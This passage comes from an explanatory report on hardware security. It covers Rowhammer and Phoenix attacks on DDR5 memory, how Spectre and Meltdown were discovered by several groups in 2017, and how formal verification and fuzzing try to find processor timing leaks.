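In the 2014 study, Kim and colleagues opened a row once, read from it many times, and closed it. They saw no flips in the three modules they tried, and concluded that repeated opening caused the errors. That was correct for the errors they had found, but it didn't rule out a different disturbance under other conditions. RowPress also complicates any defence that counts openings, since the count doesn't measure how long each one lasted.

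The physics of both effects remained uncertain for years. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* compared existing models of the cells with measurements from real chips and found that the models did not fully explain the direction of the flips, their number, or how many openings it took to cause the first one. The researchers then built simulations that matched the measurements. Until then, people designing mitigations had relied mainly on measurements of existing chips, which may not hold for the next generation.

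### DDR5 in 2025 and 2026

DDR5, the current generation of memory for PCs and servers, at first looked much safer. In 2024 researchers reported the first bit flips on an ordinary DDR5 system, which had an AMD processor, but SecurityWeek notes that their attack, ZenHammer, failed on nine of the ten devices they tried. AMD responded that its memory controllers were designed to meet industry specifications and that susceptibility varied with the memory, and it advised customers to ask their memory or system maker. That is a fair description of how the industry divides the work, but it left customers to find out for themselves whether their combination of processor and memory was safe.

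DDR5 seemed safe until September 2025, when researchers from ETH Zurich and Google disclosed Phoenix, an attack that flipped bits on all 15 DDR5 devices they tested. On a desktop computer with default settings, it gained full control of the system in as little as 109 seconds. *Phoenix* (Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues, 2026) explains that DDR5's defences have considerably fewer blind spots than DDR4's, and that these blind spots are spread over many refresh intervals. Earlier attacks could not keep track of the refreshes for long enough to exploit them. DDR5's defences were therefore a real improvement, but ZenHammer had failed mostly because of its own limits.

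All 15 devices came from SK Hynix, so the result doesn't establish how other makers' chips would fare. SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5* calls SK Hynix the largest DRAM maker. The vulnerability record, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-6202* (2025), covers SK Hynix modules produced from January 2021 to December 2024 and rates the severity as high. Owners cannot install new counters in those modules, so any remedy has to change how the rest of the computer uses them.

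AMD has since changed how its processors refresh DDR5 to protect against Rowhammer. Antipov (2026), in *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки*, reports that new firmware for several desktop motherboards turns on a "Mixed Refresh Mode" by default. How much this slows the computer is still unclear. Phoenix's discoverers measured a slowdown of 8.4% when they tripled the refresh rate, but AMD's mechanism is different, so that figure may not apply. Some computers whose owners tuned the memory by hand for speed may become unstable. The owners can switch back to the old mode, but then they lose the extra protection. Antipov also notes that nobody has confirmed a Rowhammer attack in a real incident, which makes the trade-off less attractive for a home user than for a cloud company whose customers share machines.

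For future memory, the industry has returned to counting every row's activations, which Kim and colleagues considered too expensive in 2014. Per-row activation counting (PRAC) alerts the system when a row's count gets too high. Because every row has its own count, an attacker can't exploit a shortage of counters. Google helped develop the standard, which has final approval, and expects upcoming versions of DDR5 and the low-power memory LPDDR6 to support it. Existing DDR5 systems did not support it when Phoenix became public. Google also considered encrypting memory, but concluded that this isn't a valuable defence unless the system can also verify that the encrypted data hasn't changed.

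## Who had warned of the processor flaws, and how were they found?

Researchers had published most of the ingredients of Spectre and Meltdown before 2017, some of them decades earlier, but nobody had published a description of either complete flaw. After the flaws became public, many people said that nobody could have seen them coming. Dmitry Ponomarev, a computer scientist whose research had helped lead to Spectre, told Binghamton University that it would have been impossible to predict such attacks when engineers laid the foundations of today's processors. McLellan (2018), in *Spectre/Meltdown & What It Means for Future Design 1*, wrote that the weakness had been "hiding in plain sight" for 15 to 20 years, unnoticed by anyone except perhaps an intelligence agency.

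### Leaks through timing

The oldest warning concerned programs that a customer doesn't trust. Suppose someone runs a tax calculator on private figures and wants to be sure it can't pass them to the person who wrote it. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) listed six ways the figures could get out. In the sixth, the calculator varies how heavily it uses the disk, and a second program reads the figures from the resulting changes in the machine's speed. Lampson called routes like this, which nobody intended to carry information, covert channels. Even a tiny effect on speed can be enough, because the two programs can encode the data to survive noise, though sending it may then be slow.

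Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every such channel in even a moderately complex system. He also noticed that leaks go unreported because they usually leave no sign, whereas a customer whose program gives wrong answers can show them to the seller.

However, Lampson's leaky program was designed to leak the secret, whereas a Spectre victim was not. Lampson also didn't discuss hardware caches, and his examples involve files, bills and system load.

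Military buyers took the problem seriously. Hill and colleagues mention that the US Department of Defense addressed side channels in its computer security criteria of 1983–85. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (1992) concluded that a processor shared between levels of secrecy seemed bound to be either impractical or insecure, and recommended networks whose processors each handle a single level. Following this advice strictly would have kept both flaws from carrying data between levels, but it would also have ruled out most cloud computing, where strangers share processors to save money.

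Sibert, Porras and Lindell (1995) came closer to warning of the flaws in *The Intel 80×86 processor architecture*. They examined Intel's processor family for use in secure systems and argued that hardware protection received too little scrutiny compared with software, and that this imbalance was becoming harder to justify as hardware grew more complex. They also wrote that a program could detect cache hits and misses just by timing its instructions, and that preventing this would make caches less efficient. In January 2018 a user of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange (2018) quoted that passage and asked whether it described Meltdown and Spectre. Another user answered that it identified the channel the new attacks use, but not the flaws.

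That answer is correct, but the paper contained a second clue. Dave B (2018), in *Speculation & meldown. Nothing new!*, a message to a FreeBSD mailing list, pointed out that the paper also listed a flaw, first reported in 1992, that let a processor in one of its modes fetch instructions that should have been inaccessible. So the paper described a processor that fetches across a protection boundary and a cache that reveals what a processor has fetched. It did not describe the step that connects them, in which a forbidden value determines the next fetch. According to Hackaday's *Spectre and Meltdown Attackers Always Have the Advantage* (2018), Intel's first processor in this family with speculative execution, the Pentium Pro, came out only in the year the paper was published.

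### Spying on programs that don't cooperate

Intel's Pentium 4 could run two threads, or streams of instructions, on one core at the same time, and the threads shared the core's caches. In 2005, Percival's *Cache missing for fun and profit* showed that two cooperating threads could use the shared cache as a fast covert channel, and that a malicious thread could use cache timing to spy on one that wasn't cooperating. The obvious targets were programs handling encryption keys.

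These attacks revealed which memory a program used in its normal work, so programmers could defend against them by writing encryption software whose timing and memory accesses were the same whatever the key. This defence assumes that the processor runs only the steps the programmer wrote, in the order the programmer intended, and speculation breaks that assumption.

Other researchers turned to the kernel. Operating systems load it at a random address so that attackers can't easily find it. In 2013 Ralf Hund, Carsten Willems and Thorsten Holz showed that a program could work out the kernel's layout by trying to access its memory and timing how long each refusal took. The processor was evidently doing much of the work of a read before refusing it. Two more teams confirmed this in 2016 by other methods. One included Daniel Gruss of Graz University of Technology and Anders Fogh, a malware analyst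 at the German security company G Data. In *Using Undocumented CPU Behaviour to See into Kernel Mode and Break KASLR*, Fogh and Gruss (2016) told a large security conference that processor design was "security relevant". These attacks revealed where the kernel was but not what it contained.

The same year, Ponomarev, Dmitry Evtyushkin and Nael Abu-Ghazaleh studied the collisions that occur when programs share an entry in the branch predictor. Ponomarev explained that processor makers knew about these collisions and allowed them because they reduced accuracy only slightly and allowing them kept the design simple. His team used the collisions to find where another program's code was in memory. In December, Ge, Yarom and Heiser (2016) reported that recent Intel processors had no effective way to clear the predictor's state, and that even emptying every cache did not close the timing channels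 through caches. They called for a new contract between hardware and software. Both studies treated the predictor itself as the source of the leak and did not examine what a core might reveal by running instructions after a wrong prediction.

### An experiment that nearly worked

Fogh did ask a version of that question. Fogh (2017), in *Negative Result*, published on 28 July, describes an attempt to read kernel memory from an ordinary program. As in Meltdown, later instructions were to use the forbidden value before the core acted on the error. The attempt depended on four assumptions:

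- the core keeps working after it has marked the error;
- the later instructions run before the error takes effect;
- they can bring data into the cache;
- they receive the real forbidden value.

Fogh tested the first three assumptions together on an Intel laptop processor. A later read of the chosen memory took about 71 clock ticks on average when the discarded instructions had fetched it, and about 286 when they hadn't, so all three held. He then set the kernel value to one that should have sent the fetch to a different place than a zero would, but the fetch went where a zero would have sent it. Fogh concluded that Intel's processor probably changed the value to zero before passing it on.

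That conclusion was wrong for Intel's processors in general, since the discoverers of Meltdown later read kernel data on most of them. Fogh afterwards blamed his experiment, which he had oversimplified. But he had correctly reported that discarded work left measurable traces, and that the core kept speculating after a program had violated the boundary between user and kernel. He called this a Pandora's box and warned that it was bad news for security. According to interviews in the Taipei Times, few people reacted, and his failed attempt added to other researchers' doubts that anyone could steal data this way.

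More than five months before Meltdown was disclosed, one person publicly described nearly the whole attack and reported that it didn't work. So the claim that nobody foresaw the flaws is false for Meltdown, at least in the last months before disclosure.

### Jann Horn and the Intel manuals

Intel had known about both flaws for eight weeks when Fogh's post appeared. Davies (2018), in *How a 22-Year-Old Discovered the Worst Chip Flaws in History*, tells how Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero began reading Intel's manuals, which are thousands of pages long, in late April 2017. He wanted to make sure that the hardware could handle some demanding code he had written, and wasn't looking for a flaw in processors. The manuals mentioned that data fetched after a wrong guess would remain in the chip's memory. Horn realised that his code might leak secrets this way, and then that other code might too.

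Felix Wilhelm, a colleague who had extended the branch-predictor research to virtual machines, pointed Horn to that work, which used the predictor to observe another program. Horn saw that an attacker could "invert" the technique and steer the processor into speculative work it would not otherwise do. On 1 June he reported his findings to Intel, AMD and Arm.

Gruss, whose team found the flaws months later, was a little too generous in saying that Horn had worked "from scratch" while the others had clues. Horn worked alone, but he knew the Graz team's research on timing, and he credited the 2016 study by Ponomarev's team as a starting point for his analysis of one Intel predictor. He was also in touch with the others. When Gruss (2017) proposed KAISER, later the main mitigation for Meltdown, to the Linux developers on 4 May, Horn (2017) replied the next day and copied Fogh.

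### Working backwards from the fix

The Graz team had several chances to find Meltdown earlier. Fogh discussed the idea with Gruss in August 2016, raised it again with Gruss's colleague Michael Schwarz that November, and proposed a joint project in March 2017. The team didn't believe the idea would work, and Gruss told Fogh that the chip makers would have found such an obvious hole in testing and never sold the chips. Everyone was also busy, so they finished a different project first.

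The researchers began to reconsider in the autumn of 2017, when they noticed engineers at Google, Amazon and Microsoft working hard to get KAISER into Linux, sometimes without giving a reason, which was unusual for Linux developers. Gruss recalled that Amazon had measured some operations taking about 400% longer with one patch and still wanted every Linux user to have it. That made no sense if the purpose was only to hide the kernel's location, so the team guessed that the companies knew of a much worse attack. On 3 December they tested the idea they had dismissed, and it worked. They told Intel the next day.

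Linux is open source, so the companies had to publish the fix while keeping the reason for it secret, which gave experts enough of a clue to work out the flaw.

Cyberus Technology, a small German company, based its work on Fogh's post. One evening in late November, Thomas Prescher, a former Intel engineer, tried to make sense of the post with friends in Dresden. He went home, wrote a test, and had it working by two in the morning. He remembered thinking, "It can't be true." Cyberus contacted Intel at about the same time as the Graz team, and on 13 December Intel told both groups that Horn and others had already reported the problem.

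The group around the cryptographer Paul Kocher took longer and found Spectre but not Meltdown. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the group's work grew out of conversations at a 2016 conference in California, where Daniel Genkin, Yuval Yarom and Mike Hamburg wondered whether attackers could exploit the design of processors, which Genkin called "just an idea floating around". They understood how serious it was only after they met Kocher at the following year's conference in Taiwan. Kocher had recently left a full-time job and was studying the trade-off between speed and security. He reported the group's results to Intel in December 2017. The companies had planned to announce the flaws about a week into January, but the news site The Register published the story first, and Intel confirmed it on 3 January 2018.

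### Why did they all arrive in 2017?

Four groups found these flaws within about eight months, roughly 22 years after the Pentium Pro. The timing could be a coincidence. If *n* groups work independently and each is equally likely to succeed at any time in a period, the probability that all their successes fall within some window lasting a fraction *w* of that period is *nw*ⁿ⁻¹ − (*n* − 1)*w*ⁿ. Eight months is 1/33 of 22 years, so for four groups the probability is about 1 in 9,200.

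But the groups weren't independent. The Graz team was reacting to a fix that the companies were hurrying into Linux because of Horn's report, so its discovery shouldn't count separately. Cyberus built on Fogh's work, so those two count as one line of work. That leaves three lines (Horn, Fogh with Cyberus, and Kocher's group), for which the same formula gives about 1 in 370. This is still too unlikely to be luck, but it is much less remarkable than the usual story of four teams independently making the same discovery.

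Secrecy also increased the number of groups that discovered the flaws. Researchers commonly give a company 90 days before they publish a flaw. If Horn had published his findings on that schedule, they would have been public by the end of August, and the three groups that reported to Intel in December would have read about them in the news. Schwarz said that keeping such a problem secret for around 180 days was unusual.

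In cyber.wtf's *Behind the scenes of a bug collision* (2018), Fogh gave a better explanation than chance for the rest of the overlap in discoveries. He compared processor research to mapping unknown territory, where researchers build on the same published work and so tend to explore the same gaps. By the end of 2016, they knew how to time caches, and they knew that processors did too much work on forbidden reads and that branch predictors leaked information. Fogh described Meltdown as a single blind spot surrounded by these known results, though he added that most people didn't believe there was a flaw there.

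The best evidence for this view is Fogh's account of four earlier occasions, in 2015 and 2016, when he and Gruss, or Gruss's team, were working on the same thing. The topics included a way to cause Rowhammer from a web page and a side channel in DRAM. Repeated overlaps are to be expected if researchers build on the same recent work, and would be very odd if discoveries came at random. But these overlaps are weaker evidence than they look, because the two men followed each other's work and later collaborated. Fogh also chose the papers on his map after he knew where it led, and he admitted that other people would probably choose different ones.

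Hackaday notes that by 2017 caches had also become faster while main memory lagged behind, which made the difference between a cache hit and a miss easier to measure. More people were also looking for processor flaws. Schneier (2018), in *More Spectre/Meltdown-Like Attacks*, argued that processor designers had lacked the expertise to find these flaws, while people who had it were too busy with ordinary software flaws to examine processors.

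Shared knowledge and better conditions explain why the discoveries came in the late 2010s and not in 2000, but the exact year also depended on luck. Horn happened to need the manuals for something else, and Fogh found time for his July experiment partly because his climbing partner was injured. If the flaws had become easier to find, people who don't publish their research may have found them too. Schneier said in Communications of the ACM's *When Performance Is Pursued Above All* that near-simultaneous discovery is not unusual, and that nobody knew whether the US National Security Agency or another country had already used the flaws.

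### Why the designers missed them

Horn started from a fact in Intel's own manuals, so Intel's engineers knew that a wrong guess left data behind, but they mistakenly thought it didn't matter. *Spectre/Meltdown & What It Means for Future Design 2* (McLellan, 2018) reports that Paul Turner of Google, speaking at the 2018 Hot Chips conference on processor design, traced the flaws to the assumption that mispredicted branches have no side effects. This assumption is true of the architecture, so tests against the architecture always confirmed it.

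John Hennessy, who co-wrote the standard textbooks on computer architecture, was on the same panel. "Lots of us missed this problem for about 10-15 years," he said. By his estimate, the oversight began between 2003 and 2008, around the time of the first cache-timing attacks on encryption. That seems a fairer date than 1995. Hackaday argues that Intel's original engineers made a reasonable trade-off by the standards of 1995, when few people studied hardware security and nobody had yet published the attacks that made timing a serious concern. This defence gets weaker with each later paper. By 2016, published evidence showed that the processor worked too long on forbidden reads, and Intel was still selling new chips that did so.

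The later papers had so little effect partly because processor designers and security researchers were separate communities. Hill and colleagues recall that many architects outside security and cryptography considered side channels "at most a modest concern" for private companies. They add that architecture conferences had accepted too few papers about attacks, and security conferences perhaps too many. An architect could keep up with architecture research without reading the work that Fogh later put on his map.

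Jon Masters, who led Red Hat's work on mitigations, described a similar split between hardware and software. Programmers assumed that a processor runs their instructions one after another, and nobody wrote down exactly what that assumption covered. Hardware designers developed new features without consulting software architects, and the two sides reconciled their views afterwards, if at all. Speculation made programs so much faster that few people looked into how it worked.

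Buyers encouraged this. *Spectre/Meltdown & What It Means for Future Design 3* (McLellan, 2018) reports a panel discussion in which Hennessy said that customers check a processor's speed first. He said that until a year earlier nobody would have traded performance for more security, though he conceded that the industry had never asked customers. Kocher told reporters, "The processor people were looking at performance and not looking at security." For example, designers had noticed collisions in the branch predictor, measured the lost accuracy, and sensibly decided that it was too small to fix. They didn't consider how an attacker could use the collisions when they made that measurement.

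These explanations come from people at Google, Red Hat and universities, so they describe the profession's habits, not what Intel's designers discussed among themselves. They were also given after the fact, when it is easy to blame any failure on poor communication. Closer contact might not have been enough. Gruss and Schwarz were experts in this kind of attack and had heard the idea from Fogh three times, but they still trusted the manufacturers' testing. The manufacturers were testing for wrong results, which these flaws did not produce.

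Nor would customers have reported the problem, for the reason Lampson gave in 1973.

A member of the Hot Chips audience suggested that future architectures start from a simple principle of no access without authorization. Mark Hill liked the idea, but replied that the original architects had thought they were doing this. Engineers already find it very hard to verify the protocols that keep caches consistent with one another, and Hennessy said that verifying that hardware never leaks information would require a new set of tools.

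## What did formal modelling find, and what did it leave out?

Formal modelling did not find Spectre or Meltdown before people did. Engineers had been proving properties of processors for years, but those properties concerned the results of computation. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) defines a simple processor as correct if its registers and memory match what the architecture prescribes whenever it retires an instruction, and do not change between retirements. The number of clock ticks between retirements doesn't matter.

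Reineke's example is a toy processor that takes one tick to divide by 0 or 1 and 32 ticks to divide by anything else. It always returns the prescribed result, so an engineer could prove it correct. But anyone who can time the division learns whether the divisor was 0 or 1.

People who wrote encryption software had tools that could prove that secrets never affected which branches a program took, which memory addresses it used or the inputs to any instruction whose duration varies. These proofs covered timing but not speculative execution.

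### A sound proof without a clock

The best example of this gap is seL4, a microkernel (a kernel reduced to the few functions that need full control of the machine). According to *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023), its developers have proved that it meets its specification, down to the binary code, and that it can enforce integrity, availability and confidentiality. The confidentiality proofs rule out storage channels, in which one program leaves information where another can load it, for all the architectural state that the kernel is aware of, but they explicitly do not address timing. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains that the verification does not represent time, so it cannot support any claim about timing channels.

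The seL4 confidentiality theorem holds for any machine that matches its hardware model, and that model has no caches that a program could time. Leaks through cache timing therefore don't show a mistake in the proof. Someone who had heard only that seL4 was "proved confidential" could easily have expected too much of it, but the stated assumptions were accurate.

In *Time Protection*, Ge (2018) argued that operating systems must protect time as they already protect memory, and tested a version of seL4 that does so on Arm and x86 processors. This version can give programs that must be kept apart their own copies of the kernel. Before the processor switches between copies, the kernel takes protective steps, such as clearing leftover state.

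*Can We Prove Time Protection?* claims only that a proof is possible for processors that satisfy a suitable contract with the operating system. That was a serious condition, because Ge, Yarom and Heiser had reported in 2016 that recent Intel processors had no effective way to clear the branch predictor. The 2023 work aims to extend seL4's confidentiality proofs to timing. Those proofs rely on a scheduler that gives each group of programs a fixed slice of time in turn. A group keeps its slice even when it has nothing to do, which wastes some processor time.

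### Noninterference

To prove that a processor doesn't leak, engineers first need an exact statement of what that means. The usual one is noninterference, the property that changing a secret changes nothing an unauthorised observer can see. If *p* is the public input, *s* is the secret, and Obs(*p*, *s*) is the trace, meaning the whole sequence of things the observer sees, then noninterference requires that

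Obs(*p*, *s*) = Obs(*p*, *s*′) for every *p* and every pair of secrets *s* and *s*′.

In the earlier example with one secret bit and two cache lines, noninterference holds for an observer who sees only registers and memory, but fails for one who can time the fetches.

The formula compares two runs, so it is hard to use as an oracle in ordinary testing, where a tester normally checks one run at a time against the expected result. No single run can violate noninterference, because a fetch that takes 100 nanoseconds is not an error in itself. To see the failure, a tester has to change the secret, repeat the run and compare the times.

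Hardware designers can't guarantee noninterference by themselves. Reineke describes a program that waits one second if a secret bit is 1 and 100 seconds if it is 0. This program leaks the bit on any reasonable processor, so programmers have to share the responsibility.

### Leakage contracts

A leakage contract is a written statement of what a processor may reveal through side channels when it runs a program. Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2020), in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation*, introduced a framework for writing such contracts because designers had responded to Spectre with many hardware protections but had no common way to state what each one guaranteed. The contract assigns to each run a list of observations, C(*p*, *s*), that the processor may reveal. The processor satisfies the contract if, for every program,

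whenever C(*p*, *s*) = C(*p*, *s*′), also Obs(*p*, *s*) = Obs(*p*, *s*′).

The programmer's part is to make C(*p*, *s*) the same for every secret. If both sides do their part, noninterference follows, and the programmer doesn't need to know what is inside the chip.

Reineke's toy processor satisfies a contract that reveals the divisor of every division. Under this contract, a program can safely divide a secret number by 7, because the divisor is 7 whatever the secret is, but it can't safely divide by a secret. The processor violates a contract that reveals only the number being divided, because dividing the same number by 0 takes 1 tick and by 42 takes 32 ticks, yet both divisions would produce the same list of observations.

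Guarnieri and colleagues compared several contracts on models of simple processors:

| What the processor may reveal | Which modelled processors comply | What programmers must do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Only an ideal one | Nothing |
| Which instructions run and which addresses they use, on the correct path | A simple one without speculation | Keep secrets out of branches and addresses |
| The same, on mispredicted paths too | Speculative ones, with or without the new protections | Keep secrets out of branches and addresses even on paths the program should never take |
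| Instructions, addresses and loaded values, on the correct path only | Speculative ones with the new protections | Add bounds checks to confine untrusted code |

The analysis covered protections that delay speculative loads or track the data these loads return. It confirmed that they help with sandboxing, such as when a browser confines a web page's code to its own memory. With these protections in place, ordinary bounds checks are enough. But the protections did not make traditional encryption software safe, because a program may load its key legitimately and then leak it on a mispredicted path. Programmers would still need to add extra checks or instructions that block speculation.

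Processor makers have moved some way towards such contracts. Reineke reports that Arm and Intel now offer modes in which certain instructions take the same time whatever data they process. But these modes don't rule out timing differences caused by speculation, and researchers have not yet worked out how to express the modes' guarantees precisely as leakage contracts.

### CheckMate: searching a model for a known kind of leak

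*CheckMate* (Trippel, Lustig and Martonosi, 2018) presents a tool that searches a model of a processor for leaks. The user supplies the model as logical rules about the order of events, for example that the core fetches instructions in program order. The user also supplies a leak pattern, a small arrangement of events that would let an attacker learn something from the cache.

CheckMate represents each run of a short program as a graph, with arrows from earlier events to later ones. If the arrows form a loop, some event would have to happen before itself, so the run is impossible. If there is no loop and the graph contains the leak pattern, the run is a possible attack, and the tool outputs the graph and the program. In the Meltdown graph, no arrow forces the permission check to come before the fetch. Adding one would create a loop and rule out the attack, so the graph also shows a possible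 repair.

Trippel and colleagues had previously used such graphs to check the order in which cores see one another's writes to memory. They realised that many security flaws are also problems of ordering.

The researchers tried the tool on a model of a five-stage out-of-order processor. With a pattern based on a well-known cache-timing attack, it generated programs representing Meltdown and Spectre. With a pattern from another known timing attack, it generated two new variants, which the researchers named MeltdownPrime and SpectrePrime. In these variants, the messages that keep different cores' caches consistent leave the trace. A write that one core later discards can still remove a line from another core's cache. The researchers turned SpectrePrime into a working program, and on an Intel laptop it recovered 99.95% of the characters in a test message.

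Existing software mitigations also stopped the new variants. Hardware designers had a further problem, because a processor that only kept speculative fetches out of the cache could still send the messages.

The project began before the flaws became public in January 2018, as Trippel, Lustig and Martonosi (2019) recall in *Security Verification via Automatic Hardware-Aware Exploit Synthesis*, but they published their results afterwards. They point out that the tool generated attacks that people had missed for decades. This comparison is somewhat generous to the tool, because their model included speculation and a separate stage for the permission check, and by the time they published, researchers knew that these details mattered. Someone modelling a processor in 2016 might have left them out, for the same reasons that processor designers ignored them. Still, a user could have supplied the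 leak patterns without knowing about Spectre, because the patterns came from older cache attacks.

### UPEC: comparing two copies of a processor

In *Processor Hardware Security Vulnerabilities and their Detection by Unique Program Execution* (2018), Fadiheh, Stoffel and colleagues objected that users must still think like attackers if a tool needs a leak pattern. Their method, unique program execution checking (UPEC), needs only the processor's design files and the location of the protected memory.

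UPEC applies the noninterference formula almost literally. It sets up two copies of the processor that are identical except for the secret in protected memory, and a solver looks for any program that makes the copies behave differently. If the difference affects what an architectural register contains or when its contents change, the processor leaks. If it affects only internal buffers, UPEC issues a warning, and an engineer has to work out whether the difference could spread.

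UPEC is a form of bounded model checking, which examines every possible behaviour over a limited number of clock ticks. Ordinary bounded model checking begins from one definite state, so it can miss a problem that takes a long time to develop. *MCU-Wide Timing Side Channels and Their Detection* (2023) explains that UPEC instead begins from a symbolic state that covers all possible histories. Some of the states it covers could never occur in practice, so engineers have to add constraints to exclude false alarms.

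Fadiheh and colleagues tested UPEC on RocketChip, an open processor design that runs instructions in program order. When the secret was only in main memory, they used UPEC to prove that the secret could not reach any other part of the system. When the secret was also in the cache, UPEC gave 20 warnings, and the researchers then proved that none of them led to a leak. They also found that a lock on the memory-protection settings didn't work as specified, a defect that RocketChip's developers have since fixed.

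UPEC found the timing leak, called Orc, in an altered version of RocketChip. The researchers had changed 17 of its roughly 250,000 lines to remove a short delay in the cache. The processor became faster and still passed every functional test supplied with the design. But one memory request now sometimes had to wait for another, and whether it waited depended on the secret. UPEC also found a leak like Meltdown in another altered version.

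Because the researchers made these changes themselves, the experiment shows that UPEC can find such leaks, not that RocketChip's designers had made such mistakes. It also shows that a processor can leak without out-of-order execution, and that neither leak needs branch prediction. Avoiding the most complex processors therefore does not rule out such leaks.

| | CheckMate | UPEC |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A model of the processor and a leak pattern | The design files and the location of the secret |
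| Output | Short programs that produce the pattern, with graphs | A proof that no program leaks the secret, or a counterexample |
| Size of design | A five-stage model | A single-core design of about 250,000 lines |
| Computer time | About 20 minutes to the first Meltdown program and 80 to the first Spectre program | 35 minutes to 3 hours for the main checks on the original design; 3 and 18 minutes to confirm the leaks in the altered ones |
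| Human effort | Writing the model and the pattern, and turning a result into a working attack | 5 person-hours with the secret in main memory only; 10 person-days with it in the cache |
| Date | Begun before the first public flaws, with results after them | December 2018, after the first public flaws |

Researchers later applied the approach to BOOM, an open processor with out-of-order execution. *A Scalable Formal Verification Methodology for Data-Oblivious Hardware* (2023) reports that their first attempt covered basic arithmetic and multiplication, but the proofs took so long that they had to change the method. With the new method, they found that the time taken by branches, divisions and square roots depended on the data. A fuzzer called DejaVuzz later found bugs in open processors that formal analysis had missed.

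### Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

Engineers who can't verify a whole processor at once might try to verify each part and combine the proofs. This often works for ordinary correctness, but it can fail for noninterference. McLean (1996), in *A general theory of composition for a class of "possibilistic" properties*, traces the problem to Daryl McCullough's work, beginning with *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (McCullough, 1987).

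A small example shows how two secure systems can become insecure when someone connects them. Suppose offices A and B handle secret messages. At closing time, each office announces whether the total number of messages it sent and received was odd or even. To hide how many it received, each office also sends a random number of dummy messages, which is equally likely to be odd or even. Each announcement is then as random as a coin toss, so neither office reveals anything by itself. (For systems that make random choices, noninterference means that the secret doesn't change the odds of any trace.)

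Now suppose A sends *m* dummy messages to B, and B sends *n* to A. If A also receives *e* secret messages from outside, A's total is *e* + *m* + *n* and B's is *m* + *n*. The announcements differ exactly when *e* is odd. For example, if *e* is 3, *m* is 5 and *n* is 2, A announces "even" for 10 and B announces "odd" for 7. Anyone who hears both learns that A received an odd number of secret messages.

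The leak depends on messages going both ways. If B sent its dummies somewhere else, the totals would be *e* + *m* and *m* + *n*. Comparing the announcements would reveal only whether *e* + *n* was odd, and the random *n* would hide *e*. McCullough had conjectured that composing systems without feedback preserves noninterference. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved this in *The composability of non-interference* and gave a method of composition that preserves it even with feedback. McCullough had proposed a different property, restrictiveness. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) shows that connecting systems with this property always gives a system that has it too.

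A processor contains many feedback loops. In one, the core sends requests to the cache, the cache can make the core wait, and the wait affects when the core sends its next request. The Orc leak arose in this loop. The theorems don't predict where a particular chip will leak, but they explain why separate proofs for the core and the cache would not be enough to rule out a leak.

A similar problem arises when engineers add detail to a design, which is called refinement. They often begin with a specification that allows several behaviours, and then build something that does one of them. Suppose a device holds a secret bit, and its specification allows it to output either 0 or 1 whatever the secret is. An observer who sees the output learns nothing, because either value could have occurred with either secret. An engineer then builds a device that always outputs the secret bit. This device meets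 the specification but reveals the secret.

Computer scientists call this the refinement paradox. A rule such as "never output 2" applies to each run separately, so it still holds when the engineer removes some of the allowed runs. But the security of the loose specification depended on the removed runs.

The traditional architecture is a loose specification of this kind because it does not define timing, so a processor whose timing depends on a secret is a valid refinement of it.

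### Should engineers prove or patch?

Some computer scientists respond to this history with the slogan "prove, don't patch". Patches deal with flaws that somebody has already found, possibly after an attacker did, and they can't replace the hardware in chips already sold. A proof can cover every program, including attacks nobody has imagined. Trippel and colleagues argue that no solution to Spectre and Meltdown will be generally accepted without a rigorous demonstration that it is safe. The effort can also be reasonable, since Fadiheh and colleagues needed ten person-days for the harder part of their analysis, while designing a processor of medium complexity usually takes person-years.

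The main objection is scale. In October 2026 Reineke reported that verification against leakage contracts still worked only for relatively simple processors, and not for complex commercial ones. One tool can handle BOOM, but it only identifies instructions that are safe to use with secret data. Its guarantee excludes all branches and memory accesses, even those that involve only public data, and few useful programs can do without them.

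Outsiders also can't verify a commercial chip whose design is secret, and Reineke thinks these chips are probably too complex for even their makers to verify with current methods. Chen, Cui and Zhang say in *BETA* (2024) that methods that work from a chip's design are hard to transfer to other chips, because they depend on detailed knowledge of the processor or on handmade models and proofs. So some researchers test finished chips instead, as Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues did in *Revizor* (2021).

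A more basic objection is that a proof covers only what the model includes. UPEC works from design files that describe digital logic one clock cycle at a time. These files don't describe electric charge leaking from a memory cell, so UPEC couldn't find Rowhammer in them with any amount of computing time. CHERI, an architecture that attaches bounds and permissions to every pointer to memory, has a similar limit. It can confine untrusted code much more tightly than ordinary processors can, but Reineke notes that it doesn't directly address side channels and that speculation can bypass this kind of protection.

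Processors already in use have to be patched. Proof is more practical for smaller components, such as a microkernel or a simple core, and it also forces people to state their assumptions. Anyone who read the assumptions behind seL4's proofs knew that the proofs did not cover timing, whereas buyers of ordinary processors had no comparable statement to read. Reineke suggests that engineers could design processors to satisfy a leakage contract from the start, instead of trying to verify them afterwards, but there is not yet a method for this.

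## What did fuzzing find, and what can it not see?

Fuzzing can test finished commercial processors, which are too complex or too secret for the formal methods described above. It has found serious flaws in them, but it cannot show that a processor has none. Abarajithan and colleagues describe a fuzzing campaign as a search with a limited budget of time and computing power. The input generator determines which tests are possible, the guidance uses earlier results to choose the next test, and the oracle classifies each result as a failure or not. So a campaign finds a flaw only if it generates a test that triggers the flaw before the budget runs out and the oracle flags the result as a failure.

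A good oracle can't make up for poor inputs. For example, a generator that never sends two requests at the same time won't expose a failure that depends on requests competing, however long it runs.

Guidance can also mislead. Many fuzzers measure progress by how many of a design's internal switches have flipped. In a circuit with four switches, one short test that turns them all on and then off again gets a perfect score. But over ten clock ticks the four switches can go through 2⁴⁰ different sequences, about a trillion, and the score counts nearly all of them as already covered. Abarajithan and colleagues mention an experiment in which two processor fuzzers found the same planted bugs with or without this kind of guidance, but found different ones when they started from different programs.

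### Why the oracle is the hard part

Google's OSS-Fuzz service has helped developers find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in about 1,000 open-source projects. It detects bugs mainly through signs that can be checked automatically, such as crashes, timeouts and running out of memory. These signs mean much the same thing in a PDF reader as in a web server, so the service can use one oracle, or test for failure, for many programs.

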